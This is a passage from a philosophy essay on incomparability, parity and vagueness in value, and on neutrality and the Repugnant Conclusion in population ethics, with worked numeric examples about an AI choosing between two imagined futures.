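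The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. It is hard to believe that Mozart stops being comparable with a sculptor because the sculptor gets slightly better at carving hands. But Chang admits exceptions. Some economists think that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, but still call a situation better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose you have 10 units of well-being and I have 9, and in another situation you have 9 and I have 10. This rule does not rank the two situations. But if your 9 rises to 10, the second situation becomes better, so one small change has made an incomparable pair comparable.

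Chang therefore restricts the premise to cases where a gain in one respect can make up for a loss in another. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the argument less useful against someone who doubts that longer lives can make up for less connection, and who would therefore say that the premise does not apply to the two futures.

### Whether the chain is a sorites

The argument looks a lot like the paradox of the heap. Rabinowicz (2008) notes in *Value Relations* that comparability might disappear gradually, as a heap does. Items at the start of the series would be clearly comparable with Mozart, items at the end would clearly not be, and some in between would be borderline cases.

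Chang replies that some arguments of this form are sound. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so you can add one as often as you like and still have a natural number. The form causes trouble only with vague words, and she doubts that "comparable" is vague. One thing can be slightly better than another, but it seems odd to call two things slightly comparable. She concedes that this may not be decisive.

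She also argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case. A man with thinning hair is a borderline case of baldness, and people are about as willing to call him bald as not bald. But a committee that has studied the work of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, may be inclined to judge that Aye is not more talented than Bea, and not at all inclined to judge that she is.

In her other test, Jack and Jill must sort cases into two piles. Each can toss a coin to decide whether a borderline man goes in the "bald" pile, and if they put him in different piles, they don't really disagree. But if they sort the case of Mozart and Michelangelo differently, they do disagree, and they can argue about who is more creative. A coin toss doesn't settle that question, and Chang calls what remains unsettled the "resolutional remainder".

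The test works for "bald", but Schoenfield's and Sud's theories of moral vagueness both imply that people cannot settle borderline cases of moral words by stipulation. If either is right, "better" could be vague and still leave a remainder. Chang replies in her chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that such vagueness would not explain why a choice is hard, because the choice would be just as hard after we sharpened the word. This does not seem to follow, because a theory can explain why a question has no answer without providing a way to answer it.

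The chaining argument has a further problem even if Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case. A single grain of sand is clearly not a heap, but the argument that it is one fails because it passes through borderline cases. A believer in incomparability can likewise say that Talentlessi is clearly less creative than Mozart, that Michelangelo is clearly incomparable with Mozart, and that some mediocre sculptors are borderline cases of comparability with Mozart. To exclude this, Chang needs a reason to trust her fourth premise that does not apply equally to grains of sand. She mainly appeals to how hard the premise is to deny, but the matching premise about heaps is also hard to deny, which is why the heap argument is a paradox.

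### Preferences that people may have

In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) explains parity without relying on a chain. He starts from an old idea in value theory, that calling something good means that people ought to favour it. One option is then better than another if people ought to prefer it, and two options are equally good if people ought to be indifferent between them. Joshua Gert pointed out in 2004 that "ought" has a weaker counterpart, "may", which makes room for further relations. For Rabinowicz, two options are on a par if people may prefer either one. They are incomparable if people ought neither to prefer one to the other nor to be indifferent between them.

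| Relation | Prefer Long Lives | Prefer Linked Minds | Be indifferent | Have none of these attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Lives is better | required | not permitted | not permitted | not permitted |
| Equally good | not permitted | not permitted | required | not permitted |
| On a par | permitted | permitted | either way | either way |
| Incomparable | not permitted | not permitted | not permitted | required |

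"Either way" means that the options are on a par whether or not that attitude is permissible too.

Rabinowicz defines preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. Someone who is indifferent between two options, such as identical tins of soup, chooses easily. Someone who neither prefers one option nor is indifferent sees reasons on each side and cannot balance them, so if she has to choose, she does so with the conflict unresolved. Rabinowicz is unsure whether there are real cases in which people ought to be in this state. His best candidate is the mother in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, who must decide which of her two children will live. It may be as wrong for her to prefer one child as to be indifferent between them.

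But Sophie does choose, and her choice might seem to reveal a preference. In *Value Relations Revisited*, Rabinowicz (2012) accepts that his earlier notion of preference exposed the model to objections. He now holds that to prefer one thing to another is to favour it to a greater degree, where favouring something to a given degree is an attitude to that thing alone.

If the two futures are on a par, Ana may prefer Long Lives and Ben may prefer Linked Minds. But each believes the future they prefer is better, and both beliefs would be false. The model therefore requires that people can prefer something without judging it better. A critic who thinks preferring always involves such a judgement will object that the model permits attitudes that rest on a mistake. But people do seem able to prefer one thing without judging it better, at least in small matters. For example, someone can prefer Michelangelo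 to Mozart without thinking him the greater artist.

The model also produces more relations than Chang proposed. At least one of the four possible attitudes must be permissible, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations of permissible attitudes. Parity covers four of these combinations and incomparability only one. In another combination, people may prefer Long Lives or be indifferent, but may not prefer Linked Minds. Rabinowicz suggests that Long Lives would then be at least as good as Linked Minds, although it would be neither better nor equally good.

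### The two futures in numbers

Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations*, connects permissible preferences with the weighing of different values. Options may be on a par when equally justified weightings of those values favour different options. Each permissible weighting then gives a permissible ranking. In an AI, a group of disagreeing reward models might play a similar role to these weightings.

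Let w be the weight on length of life, from 0.4 to 0.6, and let L be Long Lives' score for length. With the other scores as before, the totals are

Long Lives = wL + 4(1 − w)

Linked Minds = 4w + 9(1 − w)

The table shows what happens as L rises from its original value of 9.

| Option | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked Minds | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Long Lives, L = 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
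| Long Lives, L = 9.2 | 6.08 | 7.12 |
| Long Lives, L = 12 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

At 9, the permissible weightings disagree, so the futures are on a par. At 9.2 they still disagree. At 12, Long Lives wins on every permissible weighting and is better. Subtracting one total from the other shows where this changes:

Long Lives − Linked Minds = w(L + 1) − 5

The difference is positive for every permissible w only if L is above 11.5, and negative for every permissible w only if L is below about 7.33. Between those scores, the sign depends on w, so two options can remain on a par even after a fairly large improvement to one of them.

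The result depends on which weightings are permissible, which the model cannot determine. If the permissible weights ran from 0.52 to 0.6, the original Long Lives would rank higher on all of them and so would be better. Someone who wrongly thought that 0.4 was also permissible would mistakenly conclude that the options were on a par.

Gert had proposed a simpler model, in which each option has a range of permissible strengths of preference, and one option is better only if its whole range lies above the other's. With the totals as strengths, Long Lives ranges from 6.0 to 7.0, and the version with 9.2 for length ranges from 6.08 to 7.12. The ranges overlap, so Gert's model puts the two versions on a par, although the improved one scores higher on every weighting. Choosing other ranges would not solve the problem. Suppose we also improve Linked Minds slightly, and neither improved future is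 better than the other original. Rabinowicz shows that if each improved future's range lies wholly above its own original's, at least one of them also lies wholly above the other original's. Rabinowicz's own model avoids this by comparing the options within one ranking at a time.

Parity is not transitive. Linked Minds is on a par with both the original Long Lives and the version that scores 9.2 for length, but that version is better than the original. An agent that finds two options on a par with a third therefore still has to compare them with each other.

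### Whether this is a new relation

Each weighting in the example ranks all the options using only the three familiar relations, so calling options "on a par" may seem to be just a way of saying that the rankings disagree. Amartya Sen used nearly the same construction in 1973, counting one option as definitely better when it came higher in every ranking. Where the rankings disagreed, he treated the result as incomplete rather than introducing a fourth relation. On John Broome's rival account, such cases show that "better" is vague.

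The mathematics fits each of these readings equally well. When Long Lives' score for length rises from 11.4 to 11.6, it goes from winning on some weightings to winning on all of them. Chang can describe this as a change from being on a par with the other option to being better than it. Someone who believes in incomparability can say that a small change has made an incomparable pair comparable.

Rabinowicz can reply that he is describing which preferences people may have, and that a permissible ranking can itself contain gaps, whereas every ranking in Sen's construction is complete. This lets his model distinguish incomparability from parity. Parity can also be a distinct relation even though he defines it in terms of preference and indifference. Similarly, we can define "grandmother" using "mother" and "father", but being someone's grandmother is different from being their parent.

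But a believer in incomparability may think that people are free to prefer either of two incomparable careers, because nothing rules out either preference. Rabinowicz would say that these careers are on a par. He and the believer could then agree about which preferences are permissible and disagree only about whether to call the careers "incomparable" or "on a par". So the model shows that parity is coherent, but not that options on a par are comparable in a sense that a believer in incomparability must accept.

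Chang's own account, which Chrisoula Andreou describes in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, analyses value through the size and direction of differences rather than through permissible preferences. If one option is better, the difference has both a size and a direction. If the options are equally good, its size is zero. If they are on a par, it has a size but no direction. Parity can therefore count as a positive relation, and Chang adds that when options are on a par, people can create a reason for one by committing to it. It is less clear what the size measures. It may be how much an option would have to improve to become the better one, which for Long Lives is 2.5 points of length.

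Andreou thinks that options on a par belong to the same neighbourhood of value, but denies that they must be roughly equal. In her example, someone could spend the summer volunteering at a homeless shelter or finishing a philosophy book, and neither is better. Fostering a needy child as well would make the first summer much better, but perhaps still not better than the second. If the two original summers had been roughly equal, such a big improvement to one should have made it better than the other. The same can happen with the futures' scores. If Long Lives scored 11 for length, its totals would be 6.8 and 8.2, well above the original 6.0 and 7.0, but it would still score below Linked Minds at a weight of 0.4.

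Andreou explains the neighbourhoods as grades. A prize committee might grade two physics dissertations and a creative writing dissertation as "good". One of the physics dissertations is considerably better than the other, but the committee cannot rank the creative writing dissertation against either. It cannot split "good" into a higher and a lower grade, because the creative writing dissertation would belong in neither. On her account, two options are on a par if they share a grade even when the grades are as fine as possible, but cannot be ranked against each other.

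This is plausible for a few dissertations, but grades may become too wide to be useful when there are many more options. Suppose that a version of Linked Minds scores 12 for connection. The permissible weightings disagree on how to rank it against Long Lives with 11 or 15 for length, so all three share a grade. The original Linked Minds shares a grade with both Long Lives with 11 and the original Long Lives. All five therefore have the same grade, and further versions could extend that grade without limit in both directions. Andreou's definition suits a committee with a fixed shortlist better than an AI that could bring about any of these futures.

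## Whether incomparability is really vagueness

The scores for the two futures fit incomparability, parity and a borderline case of "better" equally well. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) proposed deciding between these descriptions by holding one option fixed, improving the other in small steps, and asking what lies between the clearly worse versions and the clearly better ones. In one of his examples, a government can preserve a rainforest or exploit it. Preservation is better if exploitation would bring almost no benefit, and exploitation is better if the benefit would be enormous. For some benefits in between, neither policy seems better.

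We can do the same with the two futures by holding Linked Minds fixed and raising Long Lives' score for length from 7 to 12. Between about 7.33 and 11.5, Long Lives is better on some permissible weightings and worse on others. There are two ways to describe this range.

| Long Lives' score for length | If the gap is incomparability | If the gap is vagueness |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Linked Minds is better | Linked Minds is better |
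| 9 | "Long Lives is better" and "Linked Minds is better" are both false | Both statements are neither true nor false |
| 12 | Long Lives is better | Long Lives is better |

Parity, like incomparability, requires that both statements be false. If Broome's argument works, it counts against both Chang and Raz.

### The collapsing principle

The argument depends on Broome's collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. He thinks the same holds for other comparatives, such as "redder" and "more impressive". One object is heavier than another if the scales tip even slightly towards it, and in the case the principle describes, x has a clear advantage over y.

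Broome supports this with an example. Canberra names its suburbs after great Australians, and each new suburb should be named after the greatest one who does not have a suburb yet. Suppose that one candidate, Wye, is definitely not greater than another, Exe, but it is unsettled whether Exe is greater than Wye. The naming committee need not hesitate to choose Exe, and he argues that the choice could be this clear only if Exe were greater.

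To see what the principle rules out, suppose that the limits of permissible weighting are themselves vague. The example has treated 0.4 as exactly the lowest permissible weight on length of life, but it would be more realistic to say that weights between 0.4 and 0.42 are borderline. If Long Lives scores 11.2 for length, it loses to Linked Minds only at weights below about 0.41. A believer in incomparability should then accept the first two of these statements, and the principle yields the third:

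1. It is false that Linked Minds is better, because Long Lives wins on weightings that are clearly permissible.
2. It is not false that Long Lives is better, because it is unsettled whether any weighting on which it loses is permissible.
3. Therefore, it is true that Long Lives is better.

So 11.2 is not a borderline score. The same reasoning applies to every score near the top of the zone, and in reverse to those near the bottom. A zone of incomparability would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, so that one extra moment of life could turn an incomparable future into a better one. Broome finds this implausible and concludes that the whole zone is vague. The principle does not apply in a vague zone, because neither of the two statements is false there.

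But Broome's view also has a sharp boundary, the score at which "Long Lives is better" stops being true and becomes neither true nor false. He admits this is paradoxical, and defends it as a lesser evil than a sudden change from true to false. The prize is also weaker evidence than he suggests. Choosing Exe is safe because nobody can say that Wye deserved the suburb more, and that would be a good reason to choose Exe even if it were unsettled whether he was greater than Wye or incomparable with him.

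### Counterexamples and a weaker principle

Erik Carlson published a counterexample to the collapsing principle in 2004. In it, Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. It may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. Yet because Beth is certainly not better than Alf, the principle implies that Alf is better, so logic alone would settle whether rhetorical skill counts.

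Broome replied that it cannot be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to something's value. Gustafsson (2018) discusses a case that avoids this reply in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* Two prospective cavaliers are alike except that one is clearly not bald and the other is borderline bald. Baldness definitely makes a cavalier worse. The borderline bald man is not the better cavalier, and whether he is the worse one seems to depend on whether he is bald, which is indeterminate. A defender of the collapsing principle could say that he is at least balder than his rival, and so slightly worse. This defence fails if being bald, rather than having less hair, makes a cavalier worse.

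Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, went further and claimed that the principle leads to contradictions. For holidays, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise size makes no difference to him. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is a better destination than Ireland, so France must be large. But it also implies that China is better than France, so France must not be large.

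Gustafsson denies that this is a strict contradiction, because France could be better than Ireland just by being borderline large. Broome disagrees in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, although the example counts against his own collapsing principle. He points out that France is not large on some acceptable ways of drawing the line. France and Ireland are then equally good, so France cannot be definitely better. Broome now accepts that the principle is not true in every case, though he thinks it may hold for less contrived comparisons.

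Carlson, and later Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz, pointed out that a weaker principle survives Elson's example. Under the same conditions, it implies only that x is at least as good as y. France can then be at least as good as Ireland, and Alf at least as good as Beth, without France or Alf being better. The weaker principle would still rule out incomparability with vague edges. At 11.2, Long Lives would have to be at least as good as Linked Minds, so the two could not be incomparable.

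Broome sees no independent reason to believe the weaker principle once the original has failed. Someone who believes in incomparability also has a reason to reject it. She thinks it is unsettled at 11.2 whether Long Lives is better than Linked Minds or incomparable with it, and if the two are incomparable, Long Lives is not at least as good. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) defends the original principle against most objections but expects a stalemate unless somebody finds a better argument for it.

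Rabinowicz shows that the original principle is equivalent to a symmetry claim, namely that if it is indeterminate whether x is better than y, it must also be indeterminate whether y is better than x. In this form, the principle looks much less like a truth of logic. He also shows how to add vagueness to his own model of parity, by letting it be vague which preferences are permissible. Vagueness and parity could then coexist, and the existence of borderline cases of "better" would not show that every gap is a borderline case.

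### The case for vagueness without the principle

Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, accepts Broome's conclusion but not his argument for it. His own argument starts from the fact that many words depend on several dimensions with no exact exchange rate between them. Katie, who lives in Sweden, can go to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, or take a cheaper and duller trip to a beach in Florida. Suppose that each holiday's score is

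S = αP + A

where P is its score for price, A is its score for adventure and α is the exchange rate. If it is vague whether α is 0.5 or 0.6, and Florida wins at one value and Churchill at the other, it is indeterminate which holiday is better. The weights on length and connection work in the same way.

Elson argues that value words must be vague if the ordinary words on which they depend are. A rich woman who gives £5 a month to charity is stingy and a poor one isn't, so a woman who is borderline rich and gives the same amount is borderline stingy. Since this kind of vagueness exists anyway, he thinks anyone who proposes a special relation between values has to show why it is needed. Vagueness also explains why gaps mostly arise when each option is better in some respect, and why such options are so rarely exactly equal, since equality would require a precise exchange rate between those respects.

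Elson accepts that this argument from simplicity does not rule out incomparability. Chang's chapter in the same collection as Broome's suggests where the argument is weakest. She says that people who disagree about how to trade off the parts of justice hold rival views about justice, rather than proposing different ways to make the word precise. Similarly, if Ana argues for a weight of 0.6 because her parents died young, she is making a claim about what matters in a life. But if Schoenfield or Sud is right that redefining moral words cannot remove their vagueness, a weight could be both a serious moral position and one way of making "better" precise.

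Broome's chapter adds an argument from gradation. Raising Long Lives' score from 8 to 11 seems to bring it closer to being better than Linked Minds. This is easy to explain if "better" is vague, because every weighting that favours Long Lives at 8 also favours it at 11, and so do some others. If the futures are incomparable at both scores, "Long Lives is better" is simply false both times. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive. Believers in parity can give much the same explanation, since more of the permissible weightings support preferring Long Lives at 11 than at 8.

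### What a stipulation leaves open

Chang denies that hard choices are vague mainly because she thinks they leave a resolutional remainder, which her Jack and Jill test was meant to reveal. In her view, a ruling by fiat can settle whether Herbert, a borderline bald man, is bald, but not whether investment banking is a better career than interior design.

The difference might lie in the stakes. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, suggests that applying a vague word can seem less arbitrary when it matters more to us how we apply it. Chang replies that the remainder is not a feeling of regret or unease, and that it also occurs when hardly anything is at stake. She imagines a primary school teacher comparing two very different finger paintings by Timmy and Tommy. Even if nobody cares which is more beautiful, the teacher does not settle the question by stipulating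 that Timmy's is.

The paintings do show that a remainder doesn't require high stakes. But Chang compares a question about one man with a question about two paintings, and that difference may explain the result. Suppose instead that the question is which of two brothers is balder. As in Dougherty's example, one has fewer hairs spread over his head and the other has more, all above his ears. A friend may declare the first brother balder to settle a one-pound bet, or a judge may have to do so because their uncle left his whole fortune to the balder one. In both cases the losing brother can still point to his bare crown, and the question seems no more closed than the one about the paintings. Yet "balder" looks like a clear example of a vague word. So the remainder may come from having to weigh different dimensions, which is where Elson locates the vagueness. Chang could answer that the brothers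 are on a par, as she suggests a bicycle and a piece of timber might be in bulkiness, but then a remainder would no longer distinguish questions of value from other questions.

Elson replies with an example from college admissions. Jess and John have one place left and two candidates, one with slightly higher test scores and the other with somewhat more hours of volunteering. In one version, they are told to admit the best candidates. In the other, they must admit whoever has higher scores unless that person has done "substantially fewer" hours, and it is vague whether the higher scorer has. Elson thinks an arbitrary choice is equally acceptable in both versions. That seems right about filling the place, but Chang can agree and say that this doesn't settle which candidate is better.

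Zeller (2025), in *Against metaphysics by fiat*, disputes the other half of Chang's contrast, arguing that stipulation does not settle even whether Herbert is bald. Herbert resembles bald men in some ways and men who aren't bald in others, and these reasons on each side remain after anyone makes a ruling. An official in a ball game can make a ball landing on the line a goal by declaring it one, but nobody has that kind of authority over the word "bald". Zeller assumes that settling a question requires conclusive reasons for the answer, which may be more than Chang means. Still, a coin toss seems to settle whether Herbert is bald only in the sense of deciding how to treat him. Magnell (2024), in *Vague Disagreements*, argues that people who explain hard choices by vagueness need not accept that stipulation can always resolve vagueness. If so, a question that stays open after a stipulation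 is not evidence against their view.

### Whether an arbitrary decision is innocent

Suppose an AI tosses a coin and produces Long Lives. Broome assumes that when only the value of two options matters, choosing one is wrong exactly if the other is better. If the futures are incomparable or on a par, it is false that Linked Minds is better, so the AI has definitely chosen permissibly, at least as far as the value of the futures is concerned. If "better" is vague, the AI's choice is wrong on weightings below 0.5 and permissible on the rest, so it is indeterminate whether the AI has given everyone the worse future. This would have been equally indeterminate if the coin had landed the other way.

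Elson is more lenient. He thinks arbitrary choice is permissible under vagueness, and that most writers on the subject agree, although he allows that tossing a coin may show too little respect when the stakes are high. But he also assumes that an option is permissible only if it is at least as good as every alternative. By itself, that assumption would make each option's permissibility indeterminate, so his view requires a separate rule for how to choose when values are vague.

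The views differ more sharply over a series of choices, which Broome illustrates with Sartre's student. Suppose people choose Linked Minds over a version of Long Lives that scores 9.2 for length. That version then becomes unavailable, but before anything has been built, they can switch to the original Long Lives, which scores 9. If they switch, they end up with a worse future than the one they turned down. If both versions of Long Lives are incomparable with Linked Minds, each choice was permissible, and Broome finds no convincing way to show that people must have chosen wrongly.

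If "better" is vague, turning down the improved version was wrong at weights above about 0.49, and switching to the original was wrong at weights below 0.5. At every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, at least one of the two choices was wrong, so it is definitely true that people chose wrongly, although there may be no fact about which choice was wrong. Broome thinks this is exactly the right result.

Chang thinks people facing a hard choice may change direction, even if it leaves them worse off, and that it is a mistake to condemn them for it. A designer who turned down a banking job need not have made an error if she later takes the same job without its bonus. Chang imagines a world in which there is always a best option or a tie and everyone can see which, and objects that people there could never determine for themselves what they have most reason to do. This does not show that vagueness is the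 wrong explanation of hard choices, because not every choice would be settled in a world full of borderline cases either. But she seems right that the designer may have done nothing wrong. Chang's defence is weaker if an AI makes both choices on everyone's behalf, because the people who lose by its change of direction have not exercised any freedom.

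## How far gaps spread when the choice is whether to create new people

Long Lives and Linked Minds would probably differ in how many people ever live, as well as how they live. If the Earth had room for 10 billion people at a time, then over 1,000 years Long Lives would contain one generation of 10 billion people, while Linked Minds, with 80-year lives, would contain 125 billion. Whether the extra 115 billion lives count in favour of Linked Minds is a question for population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares worlds with different populations. According to Andersson and Herlitz, puzzles in this field led Parfit to suggest in 1984 that value relations could be "roughed up" instead of precise.

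### Why a new life might be neither good nor bad

Many people think it good to make people happy but, in Jan Narveson's phrase, are "neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and argues that ordinary decisions rely on it. If a safer road saves a young woman's life, she may later have children, and the combined wellbeing of her descendants will generally be much greater than her own. Yet Broome knew of no economist who had counted the descendants when valuing road safety. A shortage of resources does not explain the omission, because the woman uses resources too and we still want to save her.

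The intuition has limits, because creating a life full of suffering is bad, and some people think that adding an extremely good life is good. The neutral range is the set of levels of lifetime wellbeing in between, at which an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse.

"Neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good" here. Suppose that Adam and Eve are the only people, and that levels 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range. If adding Cain at level 1 and adding him at level 3 each left the world exactly as good as before, the two enlarged worlds would be equally good. But the world in which Cain has 3 is better, because it is better for him and the same for everyone else. So at most one level can be neutral in the sense of "equally good", and if there is a whole range of neutral levels, adding Cain creates a gap.

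### Greedy neutrality

Broome's main objection is that such a gap can hide a clear harm. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, sets it out with small populations:

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

1. B is not worse than A, because it only adds Cain at a neutral level.
2. C is better than B, because Cain gains 2, Eve loses only 1, and the result is more equal.
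3. Therefore, C is not worse than A. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B.

Compared directly with A, however, C contains one bad thing, Eve's loss, and one neutral thing, Cain's existence, so it ought to be worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it prevents Eve's loss from making C worse, and it can also prevent a benefit from making an outcome better.

Adding more new people can keep larger losses to existing people from making a world worse overall. Suppose Adam has a wellbeing of 30 and Eve 40 in one world, while in another they have only 3 each, alongside 100 new people who also have 3. If the neutral range runs from 1 to 3, the second world may not be worse, even though Adam and Eve are much worse off in it.

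In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome cites an estimate that climate change will kill about 7 million people a year by 2100 in a pessimistic scenario. Climate change will also affect how many people are ever born. He expects this effect to be large, because nothing seems to bring a population back to its earlier path, so a few extra people now mean extra people in every later generation. If this change in births is neutral in the greedy sense, it will probably cancel out the badness of the deaths, and climate change will not be bad overall. We also couldn't say whether a new tax was good, since taxes affect how many children people have. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the neutral range. He thinks there is a single neutral level, though it is vague where it lies, and that a new life makes the world better if it is above that level and worse if it is below.

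### Accepting greed or narrowing the range

Rabinowicz accepts greedy neutrality. He points out that if a neutral change leaves the world's value just as it was, combining it with a harm should leave the harm intact. But a change can make the world neither better nor worse without leaving its value the same, and there is no reason to expect that such a change can't offset a harm. This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it gives up much of the intuition's practical use, because planners could safely ignore births only if births left the world's value unchanged.

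Broome also complains that adding a person, unlike the choice Sartre's student faced, involves no clash between different values, so a gap needs some other explanation. Rabinowicz's explanation is that more than one preference can be permissible. One person may favour adding a life only if it goes very well, another may set a lower threshold, and both may be reasonable.

Broome's own theory does not avoid the spread. Suppose a world's value is the sum of each person's wellbeing minus the neutral level ν. For the large example, this gives:

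| Neutral level | Adam and Eve alone | With 100 new people |
|---|---|---|
| ν = 1 | 29 + 39 = 68 | 102 × 2 = 204 |
| ν = 3 | 27 + 37 = 64 | 102 × 0 = 0 |

If it is vague whether ν is 1 or 3, it is indeterminate which world is better. Rabinowicz asks whether calling it indeterminate is any more credible than saying that neither world is better.

The size of the gap grows with the difference in population. If two worlds contain equally many people, ν cancels out of the formula and their ranking is the same at every neutral level. If one contains N more people, moving ν across the range changes the difference in value between them by N times the width of the range. Here that is 100 × 2 = 200, enough to turn a deficit of 136 for Adam and Eve's world into a lead of 64.

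A narrower range would therefore help. If it ran only from 2.5 to 3, the world with Adam and Eve alone would be better at every level in that range, and their loss would count. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and The Intuition of Neutrality*, argues that a view of parity as rough equality can be adjusted to answer Broome's complaint that the range is wide. Rabinowicz suggests counting a life as neutral only if it is neither better nor worse for the person who lives it than never existing. His suggestion abandons much of what Narveson's slogan expressed, because every life worth living would then improve the world.

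But narrowing the range cannot prevent large gaps when populations differ greatly in size. With 115 billion extra lives, a range only 0.01 wide would still shift the comparison by more than a billion units of wellbeing. If those lives fell inside the range, that shift could cancel out much of what made either future better for the people in it.

Broome allows that the intuition might still hold as a claim about duty. A couple who could improve the world by having a child may do nothing wrong by remaining childless, and perhaps governments may also ignore the value of future births. That would make decisions easier, but it would not settle which world was better.

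### Imprecision and the Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit used gaps to resist what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any world of many people with a very high quality of life, a world with some much larger number of people would be better, even if their lives were barely worth living. Anyone who thinks a greater total of happiness is always better must accept this, since enough tiny amounts add up to any total. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) discusses another argument for it, which does not rely on totals. World B has many more people than world A, each very slightly worse off, and B seems better. World C improves on B in the same way. After enough steps, the series reaches world Z, where lives are barely worth living. If each world is better than the one before, and "better" is transitive, Z is better than A.

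Parfit replied that the steps may lead to worlds that are only "imprecisely equally good". As with parity, a chain of such steps can lead from A to a worse world, Z, even though no single step makes the world worse. Parfit denied that this imprecision comes from vague concepts or missing knowledge.

Toby Handfield has shown that the series needs at least two gaps. Suppose there is only one, every other step is an improvement, and Z is worse than A. The world just before the gap is then at least as good as A, and the world just after it is no better than Z. The world before the gap is therefore better than the world after it, so there is no gap between them.

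Parfit's argument also has a version about a single life, which bears on Long Lives. If a much longer life of slightly lower quality were always better, then one of the best adult lives would be worse than an immensely long life with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops. Parfit thought the baby's life would be worse than the adult's however long it lasted. Most people would probably agree. If they are right, extra years cannot make up for every other loss.

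He went further and claimed that no gain in numbers outweighs even a slight loss of quality. This is hard to believe, because it implies that a world with millions more excellent lives would not be better if each life contained one second less pleasure.

In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang argues that what Parfit calls imprecise equality is not equality, because it is not transitive, and that he should call it parity. She also rejects his claim that there is a range of good lives that no number of lives below it could outweigh. A vast number of middle-class lives, for example, might be better than some number of upper-middle-class ones. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, she proposes that the series passes through a zone where worlds are on a par with their predecessors. This breaks the chain of improvements, even if some later worlds are better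 than some in the zone.

Chang's proposal is more flexible than Parfit's, but it still needs the strong claim that at some point there is a world that no number of slightly worse lives could improve on. Otherwise, a defender of the argument could choose populations large enough to turn every doubtful step into an improvement and reach Z again. This claim is close to what she finds implausible in Parfit's view.

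### Almost better

Neither reply explains why every step in the series looks like an improvement. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, propose that incommensurable options can be more or less close to being commensurable. They measure this by the share of permissible rankings that agree. One option is "almost better" than another if nearly all, but not all, permissible rankings place it higher. People can easily mistake an almost better option for a better one.

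Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive. Imagine four populations, each much larger than the one before but with people slightly less connected to one another. Suppose that people cannot flourish below some level of connection, that no increase in numbers makes up for this, and that three permissible rankings put the threshold in different places:

| Position | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
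|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Worst | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the three rankings place population 2 above population 1, two place 3 above 2, and two place 4 above 3. But all three place 1 above 4, so the last population is worse than the first. In a series of 101 populations built the same way, each population after the first would be above the one before it in 99 per cent of the rankings, but the first would still be above the last in every ranking.

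The proposal explains the appeal of the steps well, but it may not block every argument for Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) argue in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* that it avoids the conclusion only with serious drawbacks, because another step-by-step argument reaches the same conclusion from weaker and more compelling assumptions. The shares also depend on how much weight each ranking gets. Hájek and Rabinowicz choose those weights to fit the value judgements people already accept, so a 99 per cent share can describe a judgement but is not independent evidence for it.

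### How a wider range of weightings widens a gap

Gaps can also grow while the population stays the same. As before, Long Lives' lead over Linked Minds is w(L + 1) − 5, where w is the weight on length and L is Long Lives' score for length. If the permissible weights run from a to b, Long Lives wins on every weight only if L is above 5/a − 1, and loses on every weight only if L is below 5/b − 1.

| Permissible weights on length | Long Lives loses on all below | Long Lives wins on all above |
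|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 8.09 | 10.11 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 7.33 | 11.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 6.14 | 15.67 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 5.25 | 24 |

Widening the range of permissible weights on length from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.8 triples the range but makes the gap about four and a half times as wide, mostly by raising its upper end. At a weight of 0.4, Long Lives' 5-point deficit in connection lowers its overall score by 3 points and each extra point of length adds 0.4, so it needs a 7.5-point lead on length to make up the difference. At a weight of 0.2, the deficit lowers the score by 4 points and each point of length adds only 0.2, so the necessary lead is 20. If a weight of zero were permissible, no length of life would be enough.

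Admitting more weightings removes verdicts, though it may seem cautious because it excludes fewer people's values. Suppose Long Lives scores 11 for length and every permissible weighting counts equally. It wins on about 92 per cent of the weightings from 0.4 to 0.6, so it comes close to being better. On the wider range, it wins on only 64 per cent.

Some comparisons stay settled however wide the range becomes. A version of Linked Minds that scored 5 for length and 10 for connection would beat the original on every weighting, because it is better in both respects. A future of 1,000 years in constant pain has no advantage over 1,000 healthy years in any respect that matters, so no way of balancing them could make it the better future.

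## Acting on an incomplete ranking, and why a gap is not a tie

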